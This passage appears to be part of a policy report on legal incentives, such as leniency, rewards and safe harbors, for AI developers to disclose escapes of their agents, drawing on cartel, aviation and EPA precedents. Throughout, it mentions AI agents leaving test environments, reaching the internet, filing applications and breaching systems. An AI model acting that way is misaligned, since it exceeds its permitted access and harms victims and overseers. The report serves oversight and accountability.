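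GAO also asked defense lawyers what had persuaded their clients to apply. The lawyers for the 14 applicants from before the act all ranked prison and corporate fines first. They called the threat of private damages greatly important in three cases, moderately important in two, slightly important in seven and irrelevant in two. The lawyers for the four later applicants said the new discount had helped, but less than the threat of prison or fines. The sample is small and leaves out any firm that kept quiet because damages were too high.

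An AI developer's managers do not normally face prison for an accidental escape, so damages would probably matter more in their decision whether to report than they did for these cartels. The discount could therefore affect AI companies more than it affected cartels under the 2004 act.

The offer also attracted firms that had nothing to confess. Of the 25 applications from fiscal year 2005, the first full year under the act, 19 ended in withdrawal or rejection, 17 of them because there had been no crime. Officials think wider use of markers later reduced this problem by letting firms investigate before they applied. An AI regulator that offered a discount on damages should expect some early reports of events that turn out not to be escapes.

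### Why European firms stopped applying

EU law does not provide for treble damages, and private lawsuits over cartels used to be rare there. The EU's 2014 Damages Directive made them easier to bring, partly by requiring courts to presume that cartels cause harm. It also protected firms that confess. Courts may not order anyone to hand over a leniency statement, and a firm with immunity normally owes damages only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. It has to compensate others only if they cannot get full payment from the other cartel members.

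Cartel damages actions in the EU have grown eightfold over the past decade, according to WilmerHale's *Private Enforcement of EU Competition Law* (2025). Over several years, leniency applications fell markedly, according to Kmiecik, Burton and Gordley in Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. They say the reasons are not entirely clear, but they suspect that private lawsuits deterred applicants, because such suits were new in Europe and the eventual damages were hard to predict. The Commission responded by starting more investigations of its own.

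Damages alone don't seem to explain the decline in applications, because applications also fell in the United States, where treble damages were nothing new and the 2004 discount was still available. JD Supra describes a decline there over several years before the 2022 revision, and Clifford Chance's *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy* (2022) points to the burdens and uncertainty that applicants face. An applicant may have to spend years assisting prosecutors, often in several countries.

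A lower risk of discovery could also have contributed to the drop. *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks* lists three requirements for an effective leniency program: severe penalties, fear of detection and predictable policies. If firms saw authorities opening fewer cases on their own, they had less reason to confess. There may also have been fewer cartels, in which case the drop would be a sign of success.

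European applications have since started to recover. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* found little improvement worldwide that year, but the Commission has reported an increase, and Asian companies have returned after several years without an application. Freshfields' *European Commission says leniency returns* doubts that the Commission's changes, such as an online portal, can explain the increase, and notes that the threat of damages has not meaningfully fallen. The recovery is some evidence against the idea that damages alone had kept firms away, though companies may also have become better at estimating what a lawsuit will cost.

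In 2025, leniency applications started only 11 percent of the enforcement actions covered by the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). Complaints started 32 percent, whistleblowers started 3 percent, and authorities opened 25 percent on their own initiative. The origin of the rest is unknown. These figures apparently include non-cartel cases, where leniency is seldom available, so they understate its importance for cartels.

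British and EU officials disagree about whether to go further. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants Parliament to give the first firm to confess full immunity from private damages, because it thinks large claims discourage confession. Maria Jaspers, who heads cartel enforcement at the European Commission, opposes this. She argues that victims would lose compensation and that a bigger reward for the first firm would make others less interested in cooperating, which matters because the Commission often needs evidence from several firms.

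The objection about later applicants hardly applies to an AI escape, since there is usually only one firm to confess. But the objection about victims becomes stronger. In the two-firm cartel, the other firm still owes whatever the confessing firm is excused from paying. When a lone developer's liability is reduced, no other wrongdoer covers the difference, so the victim bears the loss unless an insurer or a public fund pays.

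### A developer without accomplices

A lone developer has no partner that could confess first and get the discount, so only the table's column where the other firm stays silent applies to it. It decides whether to report by the rule described earlier.

FREE Policy Briefs recommends leniency against corruption as well as cartels because both depend on some trust between the participants. An accidental escape involves no such trust. Prosecutors also gain less from a developer's confession, which provides evidence mainly against the developer. A cartel member's confession gives them evidence against all the others, and 99 percent of the fines in the six years after the 2004 act came from cases in which a leniency applicant helped. While a price-fixing agreement may collapse when a member leaves, an agent that has copied itself elsewhere can keep running after the developer confesses.

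The American conditions would also be poorly suited to AI escapes, because a firm that clearly led the illegal activity cannot get leniency, and the developer of an escaped agent is normally the only firm responsible for it. But a careful developer has a better moral claim to leniency than a company that deliberately cheated its customers.

Two companies may both know about an escape that neither has reported, for instance when one has built on the other's AI model and each would be liable for the full amount under the Future of Life Institute's model bill. If the law reduced liability only for the first to report, each would have a reason to report before the other, and victims could still collect the rest from the second company.

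An escape may be an accident, but hiding it usually requires several people to agree to keep quiet, which makes the concealment more like a cartel even when only one developer is involved. Some of those people may be committing a crime, and each could gain by being the first to confess. In the Uber case, prosecutors gave immunity to a company lawyer who then testified against the security chief. Under the Antitrust Division's separate policy for individuals, an employee who reports a cartel before anyone else can avoid prosecution even if the company says nothing. A similar offer to people who helped hide an escape could create a race to confess inside a single company. The offer would do little in the first days, before anyone had committed a crime by staying silent.

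### Employees and rewards

Employees who did nothing wrong don't need immunity, but money might persuade them to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who know of fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and receive a share of what it recovers.

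Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found some evidence that such payments work. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government is a major customer, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison fits the result of the laboratory experiment.

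Antitrust specialists were divided when GAO consulted 21 of them about rewards. Nine said that rewards could improve detection and deterrence, and eleven that they could hinder the Division's work. One likely difficulty is that defense lawyers can tell a jury that the main witness was paid. There was more agreement about protecting employees from retaliation, which all 16 specialists with a view supported. Congress added that protection for people who report cartels in 2020. (AI laws have begun to protect whistleblowers as well.)

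The earlier example gives a rough idea of how likely employees would have to be to speak up. A developer with a 30 percent chance of discovery would always report under full liability if that chance rose to two thirds, provided it could pay the damages. To raise the chance that far, there would have to be about a 52 percent chance that somebody inside reveals an escape that outsiders would have missed. If each person who knows about the escape has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it, 15 people would have to know. If a reward doubles each person's chance to 10 percent, eight would be enough.

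However, a reward that depends on penalties would work poorly for many escapes. If an agent enters a server and leaves without doing damage, there may be no penalty to share. Even at the model bill's ordinary maximum penalty of $5 million, a 30 percent share would be $1.5 million, which may not tempt an engineer whose shares in the company are worth more. A fixed payment for reporting a serious hidden escape would avoid both problems, although the public would have to pay for it when there was no fine. The reward should also be smaller, or zero, if the company has already reported the escape. Otherwise employees could be paid for telling the authorities what they already know.

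### Contractors, cloud providers and victims

A contractor that sets up or runs a developer's safety tests may know about an escape and be partly to blame for it, for example by leaving an internet connection open. The contractor is the closest thing to an accomplice that a lone developer is likely to have. If it could owe damages for negligence, reducing the damages for whoever reports first would give it a reason to report before the developer did. But it may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and it probably wants more work from the developer.

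Cloud providers have less to gain from reporting. They may notice unusual traffic or a large transfer of files from a customer's account, but they often can't tell whether the customer authorized it. Most would gain nothing from a reduction in damages, because the model bill already exempts them from liability. They may also be reluctant to report an AI company that is one of their largest customers. A legal duty to report certain signs of an escape would probably work better than a reward.

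Victims already have a reason to speak up, and complaints were the most common known source of enforcement actions in 2025. A company that buys from a cartel knows who its suppliers are and may become suspicious if they all raise prices on the same day. A hospital whose records have been wiped may have nobody to suspect, but it could give its server logs to an authority, which could ask each large developer whether its agents had been on the hospital's servers. A developer that lied would risk criminal charges on top of the damages, and the employees who helped write the answer would risk charges too.

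## What does aviation show about protecting people who report mistakes?

Aviation workers report their own mistakes in large numbers when they trust that nobody will use the reports to punish them. This protection mostly covers individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, and mostly for events that did no harm. After a crash, the airline still owes damages, often regardless of how careful it was. An AI developer's position is harder because the same company would make the report and pay the damages.

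### How NASA handles a report

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews but not those of other airlines.

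The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports a year later, and its part of the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet above her assigned altitude, and nobody is hurt. She sends NASA a form describing what happened, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who sees a safety problem can file one too.

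NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. They also send both kinds to the FAA, with the names still attached. The pilot's report describes neither, so NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy, though an analyst may phone her first for more details. Staff then delete anything that could identify her or the other people she mentioned, and add the report to a database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA issues a warning without names.

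The FAA may still hear about the altitude error from a controller. It may then make an official finding that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day she became aware of it or should have.

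The stamped strip is her proof. Until 2011, the ten-day deadline ran from the flight, according to *Time to file a NASA report*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. A similar deadline would have excluded most of the AI escapes of 2026, since developers often took weeks or months to notice them.

The FAA cannot use the pilot's report against her, and it waives the penalty if it learns of the violation some other way. Reporting therefore carries almost no risk for her. If there is a 10 percent chance that the FAA hears of the error from somebody else and would suspend her for 60 days, she faces six days of suspension on average if she stays silent and none if she reports. Reporting also does not make the FAA any more likely to find out. AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports* confirms that pilots often file to get the waiver.

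### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

The FAA wanted to run the 1975 program itself, but pilots did not trust the agency. Many believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier near-collision study in which they had cooperated. Most aviation organizations opposed the program, and it produced almost nothing (Eisenbraun 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

The FAA brought in NASA as what the two agencies called an "honest broker", because NASA had relevant expertise and no power to punish pilots. The aviation organizations agreed to support the new system after the FAA promised changes, including removing airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. That made the data less useful for finding out whether a particular airline or aircraft was especially dangerous.

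NASA's program received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to a NASA summary. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000. Witnesses told Congress that reports had risen about tenfold when NASA's program began. The FAA's 1975 program had also waived discipline, so the increase is some evidence that people care about who reads their reports as well as what protection the rules offer.

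Developers might distrust an AI safe harbor run by an agency that can also fine them, much as pilots distrusted the FAA. Anthropic, for example, has said it fears that parts of the government might single it out, and a company may not be much reassured by a promise from an agency it fears.

### What the protection cost enforcement

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. At the time it covered everybody involved in an incident, even if only one of them had reported it. Bond said it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. If so, the waiver had blocked about a quarter of the cases. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

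Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the numbers. In about 28 percent of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40 percent. If he was right, the waiver itself had blocked about 37 cases over two years.

The FAA and its critics compromised on roughly the present rules. The waiver of penalties now protects only the person who files a report, who must prove they filed it. It does not cover anyone with a recent violation. The FAA finishes its investigation even when it cannot impose a penalty.

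Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would discourage some reports. Any such effect was too small to stop the system from growing. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Part of that growth may reflect the new rule. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, notes that a captain can't protect the first officer by mentioning both in one report, so a single cockpit mistake can now produce two reports.

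### Reporting through the airline, and a duty to report

Many American airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs jointly with the FAA. An employee reports to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the FAA and the union. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no legal action and the committee may recommend a remedy such as more training. Reports from these programs, and from a similar one for air traffic controllers, also go into NASA's own reporting system (NASA, 2021). The airline learns about the problem directly, which a nameless report to NASA doesn't guarantee.

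Airlines can also analyze data recorded on ordinary flights for unstable landings and other warning signs. The FAA generally does not use data from approved programs to punish anyone unless the data reveals a crime or a deliberate act. These programs are aviation's closest equivalent to the large reviews of old test runs that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2026.

Under a separate FAA program for companies, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it discloses an accidental violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several days instead of stopping the violation. An FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline allowed this. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest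 agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI developer could similarly report an escape but let the test continue.

The European Union goes further by making reports compulsory. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain listed events within 72 hours. Their organization then normally has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Member states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law can override this. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections do not cover willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

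The American waiver and the European rule both reduce the risk of reporting a mistake, but the European rule also makes reporting a duty, so staying silent becomes riskier. The duty also helps people whose colleagues might resent a voluntary report, because they can say they had no choice.

### Two tests of protection

Rule changes in the United States and Denmark give some idea of how much protection matters.

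The FAA had asked pilots to report near collisions since 1959, but it believed many kept quiet for fear of punishment. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency promised not to act against anyone involved in a near collision reported to it that year, even if the report revealed a violation. According to Eisenbraun, who relied on congressional testimony, the FAA withdrew this immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the program because it received too few to be useful.

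FAA documents contradict the witnesses' dates. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) described the reporting so far as "successful" and extended the immunity through 1969. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it again through 1971. Immunity therefore lasted at least two years and probably four. The witnesses may have misdated a real fall, but they were also defending immunity against Bond's proposal. Neither Eisenbraun nor the two extensions give before-and-after counts, so this episode supports the case for protection only weakly.

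Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported letting two aircraft get too close risked punishment, and journalists could request the reports under freedom of information law. A law passed that year made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, received roughly 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it.

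Most of the 60-fold increase in Danish controllers' reports must have come from events that had previously gone unreported, since mistakes would not have risen that much in a year. But the protection can't explain the whole increase, because the law also made it an offense not to report, and controllers had campaigned for the change and presumably wanted it to work. The Danish case is better evidence for combining a duty to report with protection and confidentiality than for protection alone.

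### What a rise in reports shows about safety

The number of reports, R, depends on three things:

R = N × s × k

where N is the number of dangerous events, s the share of them that somebody reports, and k the average number of reports about each reported event. Suppose 1,000 events occur in a year and people report 2 percent of them once each, for a total of 20 reports. After a reform, events fall to 800, but people report half of them, and two people report each one. The authority now receives 800 reports, 40 times as many as before, although there are a fifth fewer dangerous events.

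A fall in reported incidents can also be misleading. After dismissing most American air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited a decline in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained raw reports and found that many had never reached the agency's database. Near-collision reports had been increasing, and the FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

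Even accurate counts of reported incidents may be a poor indicator of crashes. Moore reports that the FAA found no statistical correlation between near-collision reports and collisions. In 1985 the FAA recorded 777 near collisions, but the 24 midair collisions that year were the second-lowest total in two decades. Pilots also decided for themselves what counted as a near collision, with no minimum distance. When another FAA count of incidents doubled in 2012, an official quoted by Aviation Today (2013) attributed the increase to a broader search for problems that might otherwise have gone undetected.

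Comparisons are more convincing when the reporting rules stay the same. GAO's *Near Mid-Air Collisions* describes a before-and-after analysis of the airspace around Los Angeles, where near collisions decreased after the FAA changed its layout. Pilots presumably had the same reasons to report before and after, so the drop is easier to attribute to the new layout.

Individual reports can be useful even if the totals are not. One night a pilot approaching Las Vegas learned that controllers had cleared him down to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. His was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. (Bond maintained that the FAA already knew about most of the problems NASA's system identified, and NASA's own advisory committee conceded that it had not yet led to significant organizational changes.)

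If an AI safe harbor worked, reported escapes would probably jump in its first year, and newspapers would probably call the jump a wave of rogue AI. An authority could guard against this misreading by also checking a random sample of test records every year, which would let it estimate the actual number of escapes without relying on anyone to report them.

### Damages after a crash

None of these reporting protections cancels a victim's claim. The FAA can waive only its own penalties, so a passenger can still sue the airline.

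A US federal statute bars the use of any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident. In practice the bar covers the Board's own report, including its conclusion about the probable cause, so courts have to decide for themselves who was at fault. Victims can still use the factual reports of the Board's investigators. The investigators may also testify about what they observed, but they may not give expert opinions on the cause.

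The Board depends on the airline and the manufacturer for technical help with its investigations, and they might be less willing to help if lawyers could read the Board's conclusion to a jury. In the earlier hospital example, a similar rule would let the hospital use server logs recovered by a public investigator, but not the investigator's opinion that a second layer of isolation would have stopped the agent. The hospital would lose little under strict liability, but under negligence it might have to pay its own expert to reach the same conclusion.

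Airlines also face a form of strict liability. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international flights, a passenger injured in an accident on board can recover proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $200,000, without showing that the airline was careless. The airline can reduce this amount only if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury. It must also pay losses above the limit unless it proves that it was not at fault or that a third party was solely to blame. The convention rules out punitive damages and requires airlines to carry insurance.

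A passenger with $1 million in losses would therefore receive roughly the first $200,000 regardless of fault, and the other $800,000 unless the airline proved it was not at fault. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does the reverse, applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm.

A hospital attacked by an escaped agent may never have dealt with the agent's developer, so people under a flight path are a better comparison than passengers, who have a contract with the airline. In Britain, if part of an aircraft falls on a house, the aircraft's owner must generally pay for the damage even without proof of negligence.

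Aviation therefore has both strict liability and protected reporting, and pilots still send reports to NASA. This shows that a legal system can contain both, but it is weaker evidence that strict liability doesn't discourage reports, because the two rarely apply to the same event. Near collisions usually produce no damages, and crashes, which do, fall outside NASA's protection. Pilots who report also don't pay the damages their airline owes.

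### How an AI developer differs from a pilot

Aviation can exclude accidents from protected reporting because almost nobody can hide one. A crash leaves wreckage and missing passengers, and airlines must notify the Safety Board immediately. But an escaped AI agent can do great harm without anyone knowing whose it is. An AI safe harbor that copied this exclusion would withdraw protection when a developer has the most to gain from hiding an incident.

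Even when a mistake in the air is harmless, a pilot who keeps quiet often has to worry that other crew or the controller will report it. Bond told Congress that an observer or third party had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. Evidence of an AI escape mostly sits in the developer's own logs. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months for logs, which may end before anyone recognizes a slow attack on an agent. If an Anthropic model did file most of its visa applications in August 2025, a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence well before the review that found the applications.

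Removing names from reports would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Anyone who read about agents filling a German wiki with posts would know which company was involved.

Anonymity also conflicts with the need to compensate victims. The authority could warn a hospital that an unnamed company's agent had stolen its passwords, and the hospital could change them that day, but it would not know whom to sue. If the authority named the developer, reporting would carry a risk of lawsuits that a pilot's report to NASA does not.

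A developer also has far more to lose than a pilot does. Pilots can lose income or even a career, but the FAA can remove most of that risk by waiving a fine or suspension. If an escaped AI system caused a billion dollars in damage, the developer would owe most of that money to victims, so a regulator could not offer comparable relief by waiving its own penalties.

The aviation model fits best when an engineer inside the company makes the report. Like a pilot, an engineer may have made an honest mistake, such as leaving a network connection open during a test, and doesn't personally owe the damages. But AI engineers have no license for a regulator to suspend and are more likely to fear their employer, so the European ban on punishing staff for what they report would help them more than the FAA's waiver. It would be harder to keep such a report from harming the employer, which might respond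 by letting fewer engineers see the logs.

Aviation's approach also works well for escapes that the developer has already contained. When another airline's crew missed the Virginia mountain in 1974, nobody had a claim for damages, but other crews needed the information. Similarly, when an agent finds a new way out of a test environment and does no damage, other developers need to know how it got out. They can close the same gap without knowing which company's agent found it.

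## What do environmental laws show about audits, spills and self-reporting?

Environmental law is closer to the AI case than aviation is, because the company that reports a violation is usually the one that pays for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Some states go further and keep companies' internal audits out of court, or waive penalties for violations the audits uncover. For oil and chemical spills, federal law combines strict liability with a duty to report immediately, and makes failure to report a crime. These spill laws are the closest match to strict liability for AI escapes, and they rely more on the threat of punishment than on rewards to get companies to report.

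### EPA's Audit Policy

EPA announced its policy in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) and revised it in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the current version. The revised policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. The economic benefit part recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the gravity-based part punishes the company according to how bad the violation was.

Suppose a factory puts off buying a required $1 million filter for two years and saves $160,000 by waiting. EPA would normally add a gravity-based penalty of, say, $400,000, for a total of $560,000. The factory can avoid the $400,000 if it meets nine conditions:

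1. It found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It found and disclosed the violation before a government agency or a third party did, or was about to.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or told EPA that it needed longer, and repaired any harm.
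6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an earlier order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with EPA.

A factory that meets all nine conditions pays only the $160,000. One that fails only the first, perhaps because a worker noticed the missing filter by chance, gets 75 percent off the gravity-based penalty and pays $260,000. EPA also generally won't recommend that prosecutors charge a company that meets the last eight conditions, although it may still recommend charges against individuals.

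EPA still collects the economic benefit so that companies don't profit from complying late or gain an advantage over those that bought their filters on time. If a safety rule had required the second layer of isolation in the earlier hospital example, a developer that left it out to save $2 million would still owe the $2 million after reporting the violation. The policy reduces only penalties owed to the government, so neighbors whose well the factory polluted can still sue for all their losses.

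### How the 2026 escapes would have fared

The 21 days begin when anyone working for the facility, whatever their rank, knows enough that a reasonable person would suspect a violation. EPA may treat on-site contractors as employees for this purpose. Under this rule, unlike the Antitrust Division's, the 21 days would have begun for OpenAI in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

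OpenAI would also have missed the 21-day deadline for the Medicare breach, which it had documented by August 12 and reported on September 10, at least eight days late. (EPA can accept a late report in exceptional cases, including complex ones.) Anthropic would have met the deadline for both the visa applications and the false police tip, which it reported nine days after finding it. The limit therefore seems realistic for a developer that has found an escape, even if a full investigation takes longer.

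The fourth condition would have ruled out a discount for the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim had already gone to law enforcement. It would probably also have ruled one out for the German wiki, because outside researchers published first. Kaplow and Shavell similarly advise giving only a small discount to a firm that confesses once the authorities have evidence.

EPA's condition on repeat violations would suit AI developers badly. A company that has received a discount can't get another for a closely related violation at the same facility during the next three years. OpenAI and Anthropic each found several escapes within a few months. A developer could probably still get the discount for everything it found in a single review, because EPA counts repeats from the date the company receives notice of the earlier violation. But if its agents escaped again within the three years, it would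 have no financial reason to report the escape.

Requiring voluntary discovery could also backfire. EPA denies the discount for violations found through legally required monitoring, such as continuous measurement of a smokestack's emissions. If a statute required AI developers to monitor their agents, the same condition would remove the discount for most of the escapes that monitoring catches. EPA applies the condition only to discovery, though, so a company can still get the discount for a violation it was legally required to report.

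### Which violations companies report

The factory's choice depends on how likely EPA is to find the missing filter. Confessing costs $160,000, while staying silent costs $560,000 multiplied by the chance of discovery. Confession is therefore cheaper only if that chance is above

$160,000 / $560,000 ≈ 29 percent

If the factory found the violation by accident and would owe $260,000, the chance has to be above 46 percent. These figures also leave out the cost of the filter, which the factory must buy within about 60 days of discovering the violation if it reports the violation, but can keep postponing if it doesn't.

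Now suppose the factory's only violation is that it forgot to file a form listing the chemicals it stores. It saved almost nothing by forgetting, so EPA would forgive almost the entire penalty if it confessed. Confessing then costs less on average than staying silent, even if the chance of discovery is 1 percent. We would therefore expect companies to confess mostly to missing paperwork.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with violations that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically less serious, and more of them concerned reporting and record-keeping than actual emissions. The comparison can't show what companies kept to themselves, and companies that run audits may simply have fewer serious violations. But EPA's 2000 policy also suggests that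 companies rarely disclosed serious violations. It said that EPA had never refused a discount because of serious harm or danger, although companies had by then disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Either EPA read the exclusion for such cases very narrowly or almost no companies with serious violations applied.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), an earlier theoretical paper by the same two economists, examines why companies might not look for violations. An audit creates knowledge that others can use against the company, and if the fine is the same whether or not the company investigated, it may prefer not to know. The economists show that making the fine depend on how hard the company looked can solve this problem. Regulators usually can't observe effort directly, so the economists suggest substitutes, such as how the company found the violation and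 whether it disclosed and corrected it. EPA does something similar by forgiving all of the gravity-based penalty when a company finds a violation through a systematic audit and three quarters when it finds one by chance.

Companies say they respond to such incentives. EPA cites a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which more than half of corporate respondents said they would expand their auditing in exchange for reduced penalties. But their answers did not commit them to doing so, and companies had an interest in telling EPA's policymakers that lower penalties would work. Of those that already audited, more than 90 percent said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did, which suggests that fear of inspection was already a strong motive.

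### Inspections and what follows a disclosure

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), using data on disclosures under the Audit Policy and on enforcement at the facilities concerned. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently experienced an inspection or another enforcement measure, or if state law gave them immunity for violations they reported. Regulators don't choose facilities at random, so some of the inspected facilities may have had more to disclose. Still, the result fits the calculation above, in which the same discount works or fails depending on the chance of discovery.

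Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) studied hazardous waste facilities in the United States and also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Facilities that disclosed were then less likely to be inspected, and those with poor compliance records gained more from this than those with good ones. Stafford concluded that a facility might disclose strategically to keep inspectors away. For instance, a plant with a serious leak could report only a late form, pay no penalty and be inspected less often. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, a regulator has reason to guard against this by still checking some of the firms that admit only to minor violations.

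Whether fewer inspections are a mistake depends on what the disclosing facilities do next. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) also found that regulators moved inspections away from facilities that had disclosed violations. But those facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the authors thought the lighter treatment was justified on average. Some of the facilities may have been about to improve anyway, for example because new management had decided both to disclose violations and to fix them.

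Other studies suggest that many companies differ considerably from the average. Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with poor records were less likely to follow through. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits by Michigan manufacturers had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. A candid report from an AI developer with a bad record would give a regulator little reason to relax its oversight.

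EPA still offers and promotes the discount under its 2000 policy. Since 2015, companies have filed most disclosures through an online portal that handles routine cases automatically. EPA doesn't promise to keep the disclosures secret. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* reported that the agency expected to release them in response to public-records requests soon after receiving them, often before settling the case.

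The threat of enforcement behind the discount has weakened. In a December 2025 memo, EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff to put compliance first and to favor voluntary programs in which companies find and fix their own violations. According to Mondaq's *EPA Enforcement In 2026 Expected To Be Heavily Influenced By Pritzlaff Memo*, the memo also suspended the use of third-party audits and advanced monitoring in settlements but kept immediate formal enforcement available for significant harm. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* reports that formal enforcement is no longer the default response to a violation.

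*How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, argues that the change makes the Audit Policy more important. It may matter more to EPA, but a discount on a fine is worth less to a company that doesn't expect to be fined. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes a retreat by the agency that critics fear will have lasting effects on public health. If Short and Toffel are right about inspections, companies are now likely to disclose fewer of their expensive violations, even though the terms of the discount haven't changed.

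### Audit privilege and immunity in the states

Many companies wanted firmer protection than a policy EPA could change or decline to apply. Their favorite example was the brewer Coors, which studied its own air pollution in the early 1990s and found that spilled beer released far more polluting vapor than anyone had assumed. Coors told Colorado's regulators, who fined it about $1 million but later settled for much less.

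Oregon passed the first state audit privilege law in 1993, and Colorado followed in 1994. By the end of the decade, more than twenty states had protected audits in some form. Some of these laws make the audit report privileged, others give the company full or partial immunity from state penalties for violations it discloses and corrects, and some do both.

If a similar law covered AI audits and the developer in the hospital example had reviewed its test environment, privilege could keep the hospital from reading the engineers' conclusion that the isolation was too weak. Under immunity, the hospital could read the report, but the state could not fine the developer for what it disclosed. The hospital could still claim damages under either protection, although privilege might make negligence much harder to prove.

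EPA opposed both kinds of law. It argued that privilege hides what caused a violation, how much damage resulted and how to prevent another, even from people the violation has harmed. It also argued that immunity stops states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of the offense. Prosecutors objected that a company could label incriminating documents as part of an audit, and the state would then have to fight over each one before it could show a jury anything.

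Supporters replied that without privilege there would often be no frank report to hide, since lawyers would advise managers to put nothing in writing. They pointed out that the laws generally exclude information that companies must collect or report anyway, and withdraw protection from a company that commits fraud or fails to fix what it finds. EPA's promise not to ask routinely for audit reports binds only EPA, so a local environmental group could still demand the report in its own lawsuit. Privilege probably encourages some candid reports, but it also covers reports that the company would have written anyway.

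Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway For Preemption Of Citizen Suits* summarizes the continuing dispute over one state audit law, in force since 1995. Supporters say the law has led to the disclosure and cleanup of problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden, while opponents call its immunity a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for violators. Short and Toffel's finding that facilities disclosed more where state law gave them immunity partly supports the first view, but it doesn't show that the additional disclosures concerned serious violations.

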